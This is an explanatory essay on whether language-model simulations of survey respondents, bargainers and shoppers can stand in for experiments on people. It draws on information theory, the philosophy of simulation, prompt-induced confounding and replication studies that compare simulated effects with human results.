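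Their main measure, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted and actual percentages to match. For the three further-trained models, it was between 0.19 and 0.29 when they were asked directly and between 0.37 and 0.46 when they simulated respondents. Predicting an even split across the four options would have scored 0.27, so these simulations were less accurate than an even split. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate when asked directly, at 0.14, but the researchers did not use it to simulate respondents.

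On a second measure, which penalizes near misses less, all three base models instead did better by simulating respondents than by estimating the percentages. They could produce something they couldn't state as accurately, much as Manning and colleagues proposed. GPT-4, however, had been trained further to follow instructions, and direct questions usually worked better for such models. A survey answer involves no interaction, so the result may not carry over to bargaining or auctions. Still, it means researchers can't assume that simulation is the better way to find out what a model has learned about people.

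### What "could not say" might mean

In their conclusion, Manning and colleagues write that simulations can elicit information that was "not ex-ante available to the model". One reading is that GPT-4 did not give the information in a single direct answer. The tests support this for the version of GPT-4 and the prompts they used. For the effect estimates, the prompt told GPT-4 to output only its predictions, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

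The tests don't show whether GPT-4 could have reached the information by reasoning for longer. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the three tests with the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The abstract of the version that Manning and colleagues published in 2026 has the same findings as the 2024 paper. It would be surprising if a current reasoning model failed the auction test, which only requires recalling the rule and picking the middle of three numbers.

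The mug sale is harder to predict, because there is no textbook formula for how a seller attached to the mug haggles. A reasoning model could write out some imagined negotiations before answering, but that would itself be a small simulation. If it wrote out enough of them, its reasoning would differ from a separate simulation mainly in the computation required and the records kept. In the separate simulation, though, a program assigns the conditions and counts the deals, so the model can't skip cases that don't fit its expectations.

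Longer reasoning doesn't always help, and how the model is asked to reason seems to matter as well as how much it writes. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models were about as accurate with step-by-step reasoning as without it. Having the model first generate a range of claims about the topic brought its answers closer to the real distribution in most cases, but not reliably across tasks.

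*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) contains a design that could help separate these possibilities. The model gives a quick answer to an ethical dilemma, predicts what it would conclude after step-by-step reasoning, and then does the reasoning. Adding a simulation to the comparison would show whether the simulation reveals anything that the reasoning does not.

Contrary to the strongest reading of the claim, the trained model must have contained the information in some form. Its weights (the numbers fixed during training), the prompts and the random draws used to pick each word determine every line of the transcripts. Elsewhere in the paper, Manning and colleagues describe their aim as extracting "latent information", which is easier to defend.

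### The data processing inequality

A theorem from information theory makes the limit precise. Let P be the facts about how people behave, M the model together with its prompts, and S the simulation's output. The mutual information I(P; S) is the average number of bits by which learning S would reduce uncertainty about P. People shaped the model through the text they wrote, and the model produced the simulation. If the simulation had no other contact with people, S would add nothing about P for someone who already knew everything about M, that is, I(P; S | M) = 0.

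The information that M and S jointly carry about P can be split up in two ways:

I(P; M, S) = I(P; M) + I(P; S | M) = I(P; S) + I(P; M | S)

The term I(P; S | M) is zero and I(P; M | S) can't be negative. It follows that

I(P; S) ≤ I(P; M)

The data processing inequality implies that the simulation's output carries no more information about people than the model and the prompts already did. Random draws don't change this, because they are unrelated to how people behave. Running another 405 conversations would shrink the standard errors but could not raise this limit on information. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) makes the related argument that researchers can't strengthen a statistical inference by enlarging their sample with synthetic data.

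*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the inequality to models trained on their own output. In one example, a model inferred the requirements that replies had to meet, judged whether they met them, and then learned from its own verdicts. Over successive rounds it accepted fewer of the same replies, until it rejected nearly all of them. Its criticisms looked plausible in each round, so nobody could have spotted the drift using only the model's own output. A research system that used its own simulations to decide what to believe about people could drift in the same way.

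The inequality is less damaging to Manning and colleagues than it may seem. It sets the same upper limit on the information in a simulation and in a direct answer, because both come from the model. Either can fall well short of that limit. A simulation may therefore give a researcher more information about people than a direct answer does, though no more than the model contains. Which is more informative is an empirical question.

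What a simulation can reveal also depends on its prompts. If a researcher pastes in interviews with real shoppers, the simulation can reflect what those shoppers said. Her judgment can also add information, for example when she discards runs that seem unrealistic or adds a variable based on a theory.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with encrypted messages in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Anyone with enough computing power could decipher the messages, so under the standard theory the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. But a real reader can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted.

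Their alternative measures information relative to a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use:

usable information from X about Y = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average error the observer can achieve in predicting Y without seeing X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest average error after seeing it. Error is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the actual outcome. If V contains every possible method, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase the usable information, even though it cannot increase ordinary mutual information.

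In the auction, for example, suppose an observer can only fit straight-line formulas. Xu and colleagues show that for such an observer, usable information is proportional to the share of variation that the best formula explains. Going by the effects that Manning and colleagues report, the three budgets explain roughly 80% of the variation in price. The second-highest budget explains 97.7%. Anyone can work out the second-highest budget from the three budgets, so it adds no information in the standard sense, but it makes the information much easier for this observer to use.

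A trained model may be a similar case on a larger scale. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data can hold a lot of information about an outcome and still be of little use to a given learner because its form is complicated. Whatever GPT-4 learned about haggling is spread across so many weights that nobody can read it directly. Running conversations turns some of it into transcripts and deal rates that a researcher can read.

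Xu and colleagues say that computation can "create" usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. This wording is better for social science because "creating information" could suggest that a simulation had found out something about people that was not in the model or the prompts.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further and separate the patterns that an observer with limited computing power can learn from what looks random to that observer. Their motivating example is AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. The rules fit on a page, and someone with unlimited computing power could deduce the best moves from them, but to everyone else AlphaZero's play contained many new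 strategies.

They also trained language models to predict the output of very simple programs, each of which repeatedly updates a row of 64 cells by a fixed rule. The models learned the patterns from one rule almost immediately. They made no progress on another, whose output looked like pure noise. On a third, they kept learning more structure as training continued. The three programs were about equally simple and used the same amount of computation, so running a simulation for longer does not guarantee that it will produce anything to learn.

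Finzi and colleagues add that their measure does not assess whether the patterns are relevant to a particular task. The comparison with AlphaZero fails on this point, because AlphaZero was given the actual rules of chess, and whatever follows from them is true of chess. GPT-4's weights are not the rules of human bargaining, so a simulation could contain a great deal of learnable structure that is only about how GPT-4 bargains.

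The same framework suggests a better test than the three that Manning and colleagues ran, because it can measure how much usable information one source adds when the observer already has another. A researcher could take an outcome measured in people, give an observer the model's direct answer, and check how much adding the simulation's result improves the observer's prediction of that outcome. Manning and colleagues' data can't support this test because they contain no human outcomes.

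### How simulations produce knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* traces scientists' use of computer simulations to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. Philosophers have asked how anyone can learn about a real system by running a program instead of observing the system.

Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, answers that a simulation is an argument carried out by a computer. His example is a pendulum pushed at regular intervals and slowed by friction. The premises are the starting position, the starting speed and the equation of motion. At each small step in time, the program calculates the next position and speed from the previous ones, and the conclusion is the whole path. In some cases no exact formula for the path exists, so somebody has to go through the steps. Because computers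 round numbers, the conclusion gives the pendulum's positions only approximately.

Beisbart argues that a simulation can teach people something new even if its conclusion followed from the premises all along, because people do not automatically know everything that follows from what they know. If a physicist did not believe the conclusion before she ran the program and has good reason to believe it afterwards, she has gained knowledge. This is much the same as the argument based on usable information. It also means that "new" is relative to someone. Manning and colleagues learned new things from the 405 conversations, even though GPT-4's weights and the prompts already implied everything in them.

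On this view, a simulation's conclusions are only as reliable as its premises. Centuries of measurement support the pendulum's equation of motion. Applying the simulated mug sale to real buyers and sellers requires a premise such as "GPT-4, given this prompt, bargains as a person in that position would". Nobody has written this down as a law or tested it across the range of cases where researchers want to use it. Running the simulation can't support the premise, because the simulation already depends on it.

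In later work, Beisbart adds that besides a valid inference, scientists need reasons to believe that the computer carried out the right inference, which is why they check their code. A second programmer can check a pendulum simulation by solving the same equation and comparing the results. There is no agreed equation for haggling, so researchers can check a language model's transcripts only against human behaviour.

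Other philosophers hold that simulations produce knowledge as experiments do. Beisbart rejects this for ordinary simulations, but for language models both views seem partly right. Manning and colleagues experimented on GPT-4 by changing its prompts and observing what it did, and they learned something they could not have deduced. Extending the result from GPT-4 to people requires an argument that includes the premise about how people bargain.

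### New data from people

Li and colleagues' framework also shows what would raise the ceiling. Let H be a new set of observations of people. The total information about people is then

I(P; M, H) = I(P; M) + I(P; H | M)

The last term is the information in the new observations that was not already in the model or its prompts. It is small if H repeats a survey that appears many times in the training text, but it can be large if H describes people or situations that few have written about. A second language model is usually a poor substitute for these observations because it has probably learned from much of the same text.

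Manning and Horton (2026) put this idea to use in *General Social Agents*. They collected human choices in a small set of games, used them to build simulated players, and tested the players on related games with different structures. In 1,500 games drawn at random from a population of 883,320 that Manning and Horton had designed, these players predicted people's first moves better on average than an unmodified model did, and they also did better than the standard solutions of game theory. The human choices supplied information about how to apply the model's general knowledge.

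No one has run such a test on the mug sale. When asked directly, GPT-4 predicted that sellers who were more attached to the mug would be more likely to make a deal, but in the simulation they were less likely to. More conversations between copies of GPT-4 can't establish which is true of people. Researchers would need to observe roughly 800 real negotiations to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in deal rates as large as the simulated one, which was about 10 percentage points between the least and most attached sellers.

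## When a prompt changes one thing, does anything else change with it?

In a mug sale with real people, drawing the buyers' budgets by lottery would isolate the effect of the budget because everything else about the buyers is fixed before the draw. A buyer who drew $20 would have the same income, haggling experience and taste in mugs as if she had drawn $10.

A simulated buyer has no traits before the draw. Any income or experience it displays comes from text that the model generates in reply to a prompt, and the prompt already contains the budget. The model may therefore portray a buyer with $20 as a different sort of person from a buyer with $10. Manning and colleagues left plenty of room for this by putting so little background in their prompts. They nevertheless call all their estimates unbiased because the program randomised the causes, and write that "identification is guaranteed".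 (An effect is identified if enough data of the same kind would reveal its true size.)

### Forty groceries at eleven prices

The clearest evidence of a problem comes from *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025), which tested 40 products from Walmart's website, including Coca-Cola, cat food and batteries, at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Gui and Toubia prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a customer who sees the product at that price in a grocery store and either buys it or doesn't. The prompt contained nothing else about the customer or the shop. They collected 50 answers for each product and price, or 22,000 in all.

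In separate prompts, GPT-4o mini filled in the missing details. One prompt had a blank for the price the customer had paid last time, and the model filled in a higher past price when the current price was higher. The same happened with the price of a rival brand and the number of days until the product expired. These are sensible guesses about real shops, where a high price today usually goes with a high price last month. But in an experiment, changing today's price can't change what the customer paid last month.

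Gui and Toubia also ran a preregistered survey of 1,000 people, chosen to be representative of the US population, who saw the same products at randomly drawn prices. The share who said they would buy fell steadily as the price rose. With GPT-4o mini, purchases first rose with price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. An earlier version of the paper, Gui and Toubia (2023), had reported "implausibly flat" demand curves.

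The filled-in details could produce both shapes. If rival brands become more expensive along with the product, a high price puts off fewer customers. If a very low price suggests that the product is about to expire, it attracts fewer. Gui and Toubia express this with a simple equation, Y = βD + U, where Y is the purchase, D is the price, β is the true effect of price and U is everything unstated that also affects the purchase. A regression of purchases on price then gives:

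estimated effect = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

The last term is the average change in U when the price rises by a dollar. Random assignment of prices makes it zero for real customers. Suppose an extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, but also raises the rival price implicit in the model's answers by 60 cents. If each extra dollar on the rival's price raises the chance of a purchase by 8 points, the estimated effect is −10 + 0.6 × 8 = −5.2 points, about half the true effect of −10.

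The experiment shows that GPT-4o mini links price to the filled-in details and that its demand curve is wrong. This makes it plausible that the details caused the inverted U, but doesn't show that they did, because the questions about the details and the question about buying were in different prompts.

### One prompt for two questions

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. A prompt that describes a product priced at $5 could mean that an experimenter set the price at $5 whatever the circumstances, or that the product happens to cost $5, in which case the price is a clue to the type of shop, the rival brands and much else. In the notation of causal inference, the distribution of the customer's response is P(Y | do(D)) in the first case and P(Y | D) in the second, and the two generally differ.

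The formal argument starts with a prompting strategy s, which turns each question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous when two questions with different correct answers, q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, lead to the same prompt p. No model, however capable, can answer both correctly, because it receives the same text in both cases and a reply that is correct for q<sub>1</sub> is wrong for q<sub>2</sub>.

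This is true, but it doesn't prove that simulated experiments fail. A researcher who wants the effect of a price change needs only the answer to the experimental question, which a model could in principle always give. Gui and Toubia also make the empirical claim that models trained mostly on observational records will tend to answer the observational question instead. If they do, the prompt for each price gets its own assumptions, so the simulated customers at $2 and at $12 are in different shops.

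The simulated customers may differ too. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks in generalities, the model may respond as someone less active would. A difference in satisfaction between the two simulated men might then reflect who they are rather than which coach is better.

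Let L be the description in the prompt, a the experimental condition, x a full set of personal traits and Y the outcome. The average outcome is:

in a randomised experiment: Σ E(Y | a, x, L) × P(x | L)

in a simulation: Σ E(Y | a, x, L) × P(x | a, L)

The only difference is the extra *a* in the last term. In the simulation, the mix of people depends on the condition, as it does in observational data when people choose their own treatment.

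Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking simulated people about things the experiment should not alter, such as their race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative controls. In one experiment, a leading statement preceded a political survey question. In two others, simulated people talked to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. Before any correction, most of the models gave noticeably different answers to the control questions in the two conditions. Sampling noise makes the measure of difference slightly above zero even without drift. Some controls are also weaker than others, since a leading statement might really sway a person's declared ideology, though it should not change their race.

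### Adding details

One response is to state the missing details so that the model can't vary them. Gui and Toubia first gave each simulated customer an age, income, occupation and other demographic traits. This brought the demand curve closer to the human one, but the two still didn't match. They then fixed the price of a rival drink at $8.26, the regular price of Coca-Cola. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost $8.26 or less and refused it if it cost more.

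Real shoppers don't all behave like this, because many never look at the rival's price. Focalism is psychologists' term for giving too much weight to whatever a question mentions. An analyst of human data can adjust for the rival's price after people have chosen, without drawing their attention to it. In a simulation, the price has to go into the prompt, where it can change the choice.

Gui and Toubia also tested longer descriptions, using traits and purchase answers from a separate panel of real people. With 14 demographic traits, predicted purchase rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how readily each person spends money reduced the error to 9.7 points. As they added more traits, including attitudes to risk, financial literacy and environmental views, the error rose to 20.3 points at 25 traits and was 19.3 with all 30. They suggest focalism as the reason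 for the increase. They added the traits in only one order, so it is hard to tell whether the problem was too many details or the wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about which details help. They asked the simulated person about a trait in both conditions, picked one of the answers at random and wrote it into both prompts. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models, while adding religion and questions closely related to the topic reduced it. The estimated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted them. The method made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B in the conversations about books and films.

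Some details are hard to hold constant because the simulated person should have no preference about them. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated person's attitude to risk and looked at which colour of phone case the person chose. The change hardly affected the choice when the prompt stated a strong colour preference, but it did affect the choice when the prompt said the person had no preference. Across 477 test cases covering this and a similar pair of traits, between 38% and 76% shifted noticeably when the prompt said the person had no preference, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.6% when it stated a definite preference.

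Ren and colleagues then altered the models' internal processing so that the models could not use the description of the person's attitude to risk while comparing the options. This removed most of the unwanted shift, but also nearly all of the intended effect on risky choices. The two effects seem to depend on the same mechanism, so there may be no simple way to remove one and keep the other.

### Telling the model about the experiment

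Gui and Toubia's own remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. Researchers normally keep human participants blind to the design so that they don't adjust their answers to suit the hypothesis. In the unblinded prompt, Gui and Toubia tell the model that the price is chosen at random, give its lowest and highest possible values, and add that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation.

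Unblinding reduced the error of every model tested by between 1% and more than 60%. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included reasoning models. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell by a quarter, from 53 to 40 percentage points. Both errors are large, and the blinded one is worse than always guessing a 50% chance of purchase, which can't be wrong by more than 50 points.

In this test, however, Gui and Toubia changed the model's role as well as whether the prompt was blinded. The blinded prompt casts the model as a customer, while the unblinded one casts it as an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from asking the model to forecast instead of role-play, since models with further training usually forecast survey answers better than they simulate respondents.

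*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, which kept the customer role and only added a description of the study. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all reproduced the human pattern with the description and failed to without it. GPT-4o's written reasoning suggested another cause of the inverted U. Without the description, it treated a price of zero as a mistake and declined to buy, whereas with the description it treated the product as free. This can't explain the rise at other low prices unless the model treated those as suspicious too.

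Unblinding the model, by telling it what the study varies, may lead it to produce the answer the researchers seem to expect. This is a particular worry with prices, because economics textbooks teach that demand falls as price rises. A downward-sloping demand curve is therefore weak evidence that the simulation has improved. Matching the level of purchases at each price, as Gui and Toubia tried to do, is a harder test.

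Learning a study's hypothesis may affect people's behaviour less than researchers have feared. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes studies in which some of 2,254 participants learned the hypothesis. Their beliefs about the hypothesis changed, but there was no evidence that their behaviour did. This is only modest reassurance about language models, because developers train them to follow instructions and be helpful.

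A crowdfunding game provides some evidence that models don't automatically give the expected answer. Investors in the game judged inventions of unknown quality, and inventors could promise them a bonus if the funding failed. Among people, good inventions won funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result, even with a description of both conditions. It matched people only after the researchers also told it to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched people with only the description. But researchers can't add instructions until a simulation matches people unless they already know the human result.

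Ren and colleagues found a case where disclosure didn't work. Simulated investors chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and the prompt stated that the funds' brochure colours were random and that the investor had no colour preference. A taste for risk raised the chance of choosing the volatile fund by 95 percentage points when its brochure was vivid and the other muted, but by only 69.5 points when the colours were swapped. These figures are averages over five models. Three showed a large gap and two showed almost none. Two of the three models with large gaps correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the investor had no colour preference. Asking a model about its assumptions, as in the studies by Gui and Toubia and by Lin and colleagues, can therefore miss influences on its choices.

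Unblinding is also awkward for simulated conversations like the mug sale. If the seller's prompt revealed that budgets ranged from $3 to $25, the seller could bargain using information that real sellers lack. Asking the model to predict the outcome as an outside forecaster would avoid this, but the model would no longer be simulating the conversation.

### Unblinding and further training

Gui and Toubia next trained GPT-4o mini on their survey's answers for three product groups, such as drinks or household goods, and tested it on a fourth. In some versions they added 10,000 Amazon purchase records, which are misleading because they include only decisions to buy. The table gives the average error in purchase rates, in percentage points.

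| Further training | Blinded test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey, blinded | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey, unblinded | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Training on the human survey data with blinded prompts cut the error by 40 points, and unblinding the prompts in both training and testing cut it by only two more. Unblinding mattered more once the Amazon records were included. With blinded prompts throughout, adding those records raised the error from 13.4 to 23.3 points, but unblinding the test prompt alone lowered it to 12.6. Gui and Toubia conclude that the description helps the model weight each kind of data correctly. The wording might also have worked as a simple label for the survey data, because the Amazon examples used the same opening instruction as the blinded survey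 prompts.

### Do human experiments have the same problem?

Horton and colleagues reply that simulated experiments are still perfectly randomised, and that the problem Gui and Toubia have identified is one of external validity, which is whether a result carries over to other settings. They illustrate it with a simulated employer choosing between two dishwashers, one with a year's experience and one with none. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 on average across 43 models. When the prompt also stated that dishwashers typically ask for $12, the increase was $1.98. Without that figure, the models may have inferred the usual wage from the applicants' requests, which the minimum wage had pushed up. Horton and colleagues think human employers would probably do the same.

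Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that telling people an imaginary country is a democracy also changes their beliefs about where it is. Those beliefs confound an estimate of the effect of democracy alone, even though the researcher randomised the description.

Experiments with human subjects have this problem too, but it goes further in a simulation. A human reader's beliefs about the imaginary country may change, but her own age, income and past purchases stay the same. A simulated subject has no such fixed background. Lin and colleagues therefore treat drift as a problem of internal validity, meaning whether the experiment measures the intended effect even in its own setting.

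The disagreement is largely about what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is the prompt's text, Horton and colleagues are right, and so are Manning and colleagues when they write that identification is guaranteed. The program set the text independently of everything else, so any systematic difference in the output is an effect of the text. If the treatment is what the text describes, such as a price or a budget with all else equal, randomising the text isn't enough to identify its effect.

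### From a line of text to a budget or a conviction

In the bail experiment, one more conviction in the prompt raised bail by about $522. Before calling this the effect of a prior conviction, a researcher has to decide what should stay the same. A real judge who sees a longer record may conclude that the defendant is more likely to reoffend. That inference is part of how a record affects bail, so the researcher shouldn't hold it fixed. But if the longer record also led the model to portray the $50,000 fraud as more deliberate, or the defence lawyer as less competent, the estimate would mix the effect of the record with the effects of those unrelated changes.

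The intended comparison is simpler for the mug, since a lottery would change only the buyer's money. But the line about the buyer's budget could also affect how valuable the mug seems or how experienced the buyer is at haggling. The estimated effect of the seller's attachment has the same weakness, because a very attached seller might also seem older or less in need of money.

Researchers can check for this with little effort. After each conversation, they can ask the simulated buyer about its income and its experience of haggling, and see whether the answers vary with the budget. They can also reword the budget, or add an irrelevant detail such as the colour of the mug, and see whether the estimate changes. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, because the models in Ren and colleagues' study reported their colour preferences correctly, yet colour still affected their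 choices.

Even if the line changed only the budget, researchers would need human data before applying the result to people, either to compare with the simulation or to calibrate it statistically. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) proposes a sequence of tests for simulators. Its requirements include a prompt that contains every relevant trait, a neutral description of the treatment and outputs on a real-world scale. It reports that no language-model simulator has passed all the tests for any specific causal question.

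## How often do simulated results match experiments on people?

The most direct check on simulated experiments is to rerun published studies with simulated subjects and count how often the results agree. The count depends heavily on the definition of agreement, because a simulation can get the direction of an effect right but make it five times too large, or reproduce every real effect along with many that people don't show.

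### Models from 2026

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) simulated 15 experiments from psychology and management journals, using three leading models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) and a smaller one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each model played about 95 participants in each of 45 experimental conditions. The paper also tested Chiron, a version of the Qwen model that Ye and colleagues had trained further on human data, including the results of 63 other experiments.

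| Measure | Four models without the extra training | Chiron |
|---|---|---|
| Effects in the right direction, out of 42 | 33 to 35 | 38 |
| Correlation with human effect sizes (25 effects) | 0.54 to 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average error in Cohen's *d* (25 effects) | 0.80 to 3.90 | 0.22 |
| True positives: significant in people and in the simulation | 29 to 31 | 20 |
| True negatives: significant in neither | 2 to 5 | 14 |

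The four models predicted the direction of effects fairly well, but not their size. Tossing a coin would get about 21 of the directions right. Size was measured with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large. The three leading models' estimates of *d* were off by between 1.25 and 3.90 on average, which is more than the size of most real effects.

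Much of this error comes from the divisor, the standard deviation, because simulated people give answers that are too alike. Suppose a message raises the average rating on a seven-point scale from 4.0 to 4.3, and the standard deviation among people is 1.5. Then *d* is 0.2, and an experiment with 95 people per group would usually not find a significant effect. If a simulation of the same size gets the rise of 0.3 right but has a standard deviation of only 0.3, *d* is 1.0 and the p-value is far below 0.001. Even a rise of 0.1, which might come from a quirk of the wording, would be significant in this simulation. In one of the 15 studies, the three leading models gave answers with no variation within the conditions being compared.

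Ye and colleagues blame the training that makes models helpful, which rewards typical and socially desirable answers. In their comparison, the Qwen model had smaller errors than the three stronger models, but this is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

Chiron's results suggest that human data can fix much of the problem. But its developers ran the test themselves. They had also trained Chiron on experiments from the same group of journals as the test experiments, so it may do less well on other kinds of experiment.

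### What a significant simulated result is worth

A researcher who gets a significant result from a simulation wants to know how much more confident she should be that people show the effect. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of real effects for which the simulation gives a significant result, and the false-positive rate is the share of effects that don't exist for which it also gives one. If the two rates are equal, a significant result is no evidence that an effect is real, even if the true-positive rate is high.

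Ye and colleagues published enough scores to do this calculation for one model, the best of the four without extra training. Across the 53 human effects they tested for significance, it had 31 true positives and 5 true negatives, which follows from its F1 score (a measure that combines true positives with both kinds of error). Between 31 and 39 of the effects must have been significant, because this model correctly identified 31 that were and Chiron correctly identified 14 that were not. If 35 were significant and 18 were not, the model's true-positive rate was 31/35, or 89%, and its false-positive rate was 13/18, or 72%. The ratio of these rates is 1.23, so a researcher who thought an effect had a 50% chance of existing should raise that to 55% if the model predicts it. The other possible splits give almost the same answer.

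The model with the lowest F1 score had 30 true positives and 2 true negatives. If an effect had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, a significant result from that model would put the chance between 47% and 52%. A significant result from Chiron would raise it to at least 64%. There were only about 18 cases where the effect was absent, too few to estimate these percentages precisely, but 47% and 52% are so close to 50% that a significant effect in an ordinary simulation clearly deserves little weight.

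Non-significant results are rare in such simulations. The best model produced between 5 and 13 of them, of which 5 were correct. This evidence therefore doesn't justify concluding that an effect is absent when a simulation fails to find it.

Cui and colleagues (2025) found similar results in an older and larger comparison, which simulated 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model. They also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If one model had both rates, the ratio of the first to the second would be 0.98, and a significant simulated result would lower a 50% belief in an effect to 49%. This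 calculation is only an illustration, because the two figures are the highest across several models and may belong to different ones. It does show why the 81% alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a program that called every effect significant in the right direction would have scored 100%.

The simulations did worse on interactions between causes. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4's success rate in the work of Cui and colleagues was 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. Many social science theories are about interactions, such as whether a message that persuades one group puts off another.

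### Ranking treatments

The most favourable evidence comes from survey experiments, in which people read a short text and then answer questions about their attitudes or intentions. For their 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They prompted GPT-4 to answer as various Americans who had seen each text, and compared its average answers across conditions. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

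The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), was published in *Nature* and reports similar results for 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports high correlations for leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But the simulations systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology.

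The correlation measures how well a simulation ranks treatments, and it would still have been 1 if GPT-4 had doubled every effect. If effects follow a bell curve and the correlation is *r*, the treatment with the larger simulated effect also has the larger effect in people in a fraction ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. At a correlation of 0.85, this is 82% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.54 to 0.70, the range for the 2026 models in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, it is 68% to 75%.

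These figures probably overstate how well a simulation can help someone choose between versions of the same message. Pairs drawn from a mixed collection often involve very different texts and topics, which makes it easier to tell which effect is larger. A megastudy, which tests many treatments against the same outcome, is closer to that choice. Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though these were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so their errors seem to be partly different.

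Ranking treatments by simulation is useful even when the ranking is fairly unreliable, because researchers can still test the chosen treatments on people. Luke Hewitt told Miller that if he were designing a study to shift attitudes to climate change or vaccines, he would "definitely first simulate that experiment" and use the results to add to his own intuition.

How much simulations inflate effects depends on the model and the kind of outcome, so researchers can't correct for it simply by halving the simulated effects. Work on climate messages shows how much the inflation can vary.

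### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers who have no experimental results for comparison often check whether simulated answers look like human ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check works. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 climate messages or none. Three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on scales from 0 to 100.

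The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, compared with 23 to 24 for two simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the messages' average effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Two methods can therefore predict individual answers about equally well even when one has about twice the error in estimating effects. The regressions learned from human answers in the same experiment, so the comparison doesn't show that regression is a practical substitute in a new setting.

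Choosing prompts by realism can make estimates of a message's effect less accurate. Li and Ji used people who had seen no message to find the prompt that best matched individual answers, which was one that included examples of how similar people had answered. When they applied it to the whole experiment, the error in estimated effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For environmental action, Claude's error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which told the models to reason through a psychological theory of values and norms, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a researcher choosing by realism would not have picked it.

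Environmental action was the hardest outcome to simulate. Among people, belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action, because many who worry about the climate do little about it. The correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers, and 0.75 with the prompt based on psychological theory. The model seems to have based its predictions of action partly on its predictions of belief. Li and Ji then rewrote some messages to argue the opposite case. Reversing a message about the scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by 4.5 points, as it should, but lowered the predicted effect on action by only 1.3. Removing the persuasive content without reversing it raised the predicted effect on action by 3.5 points.

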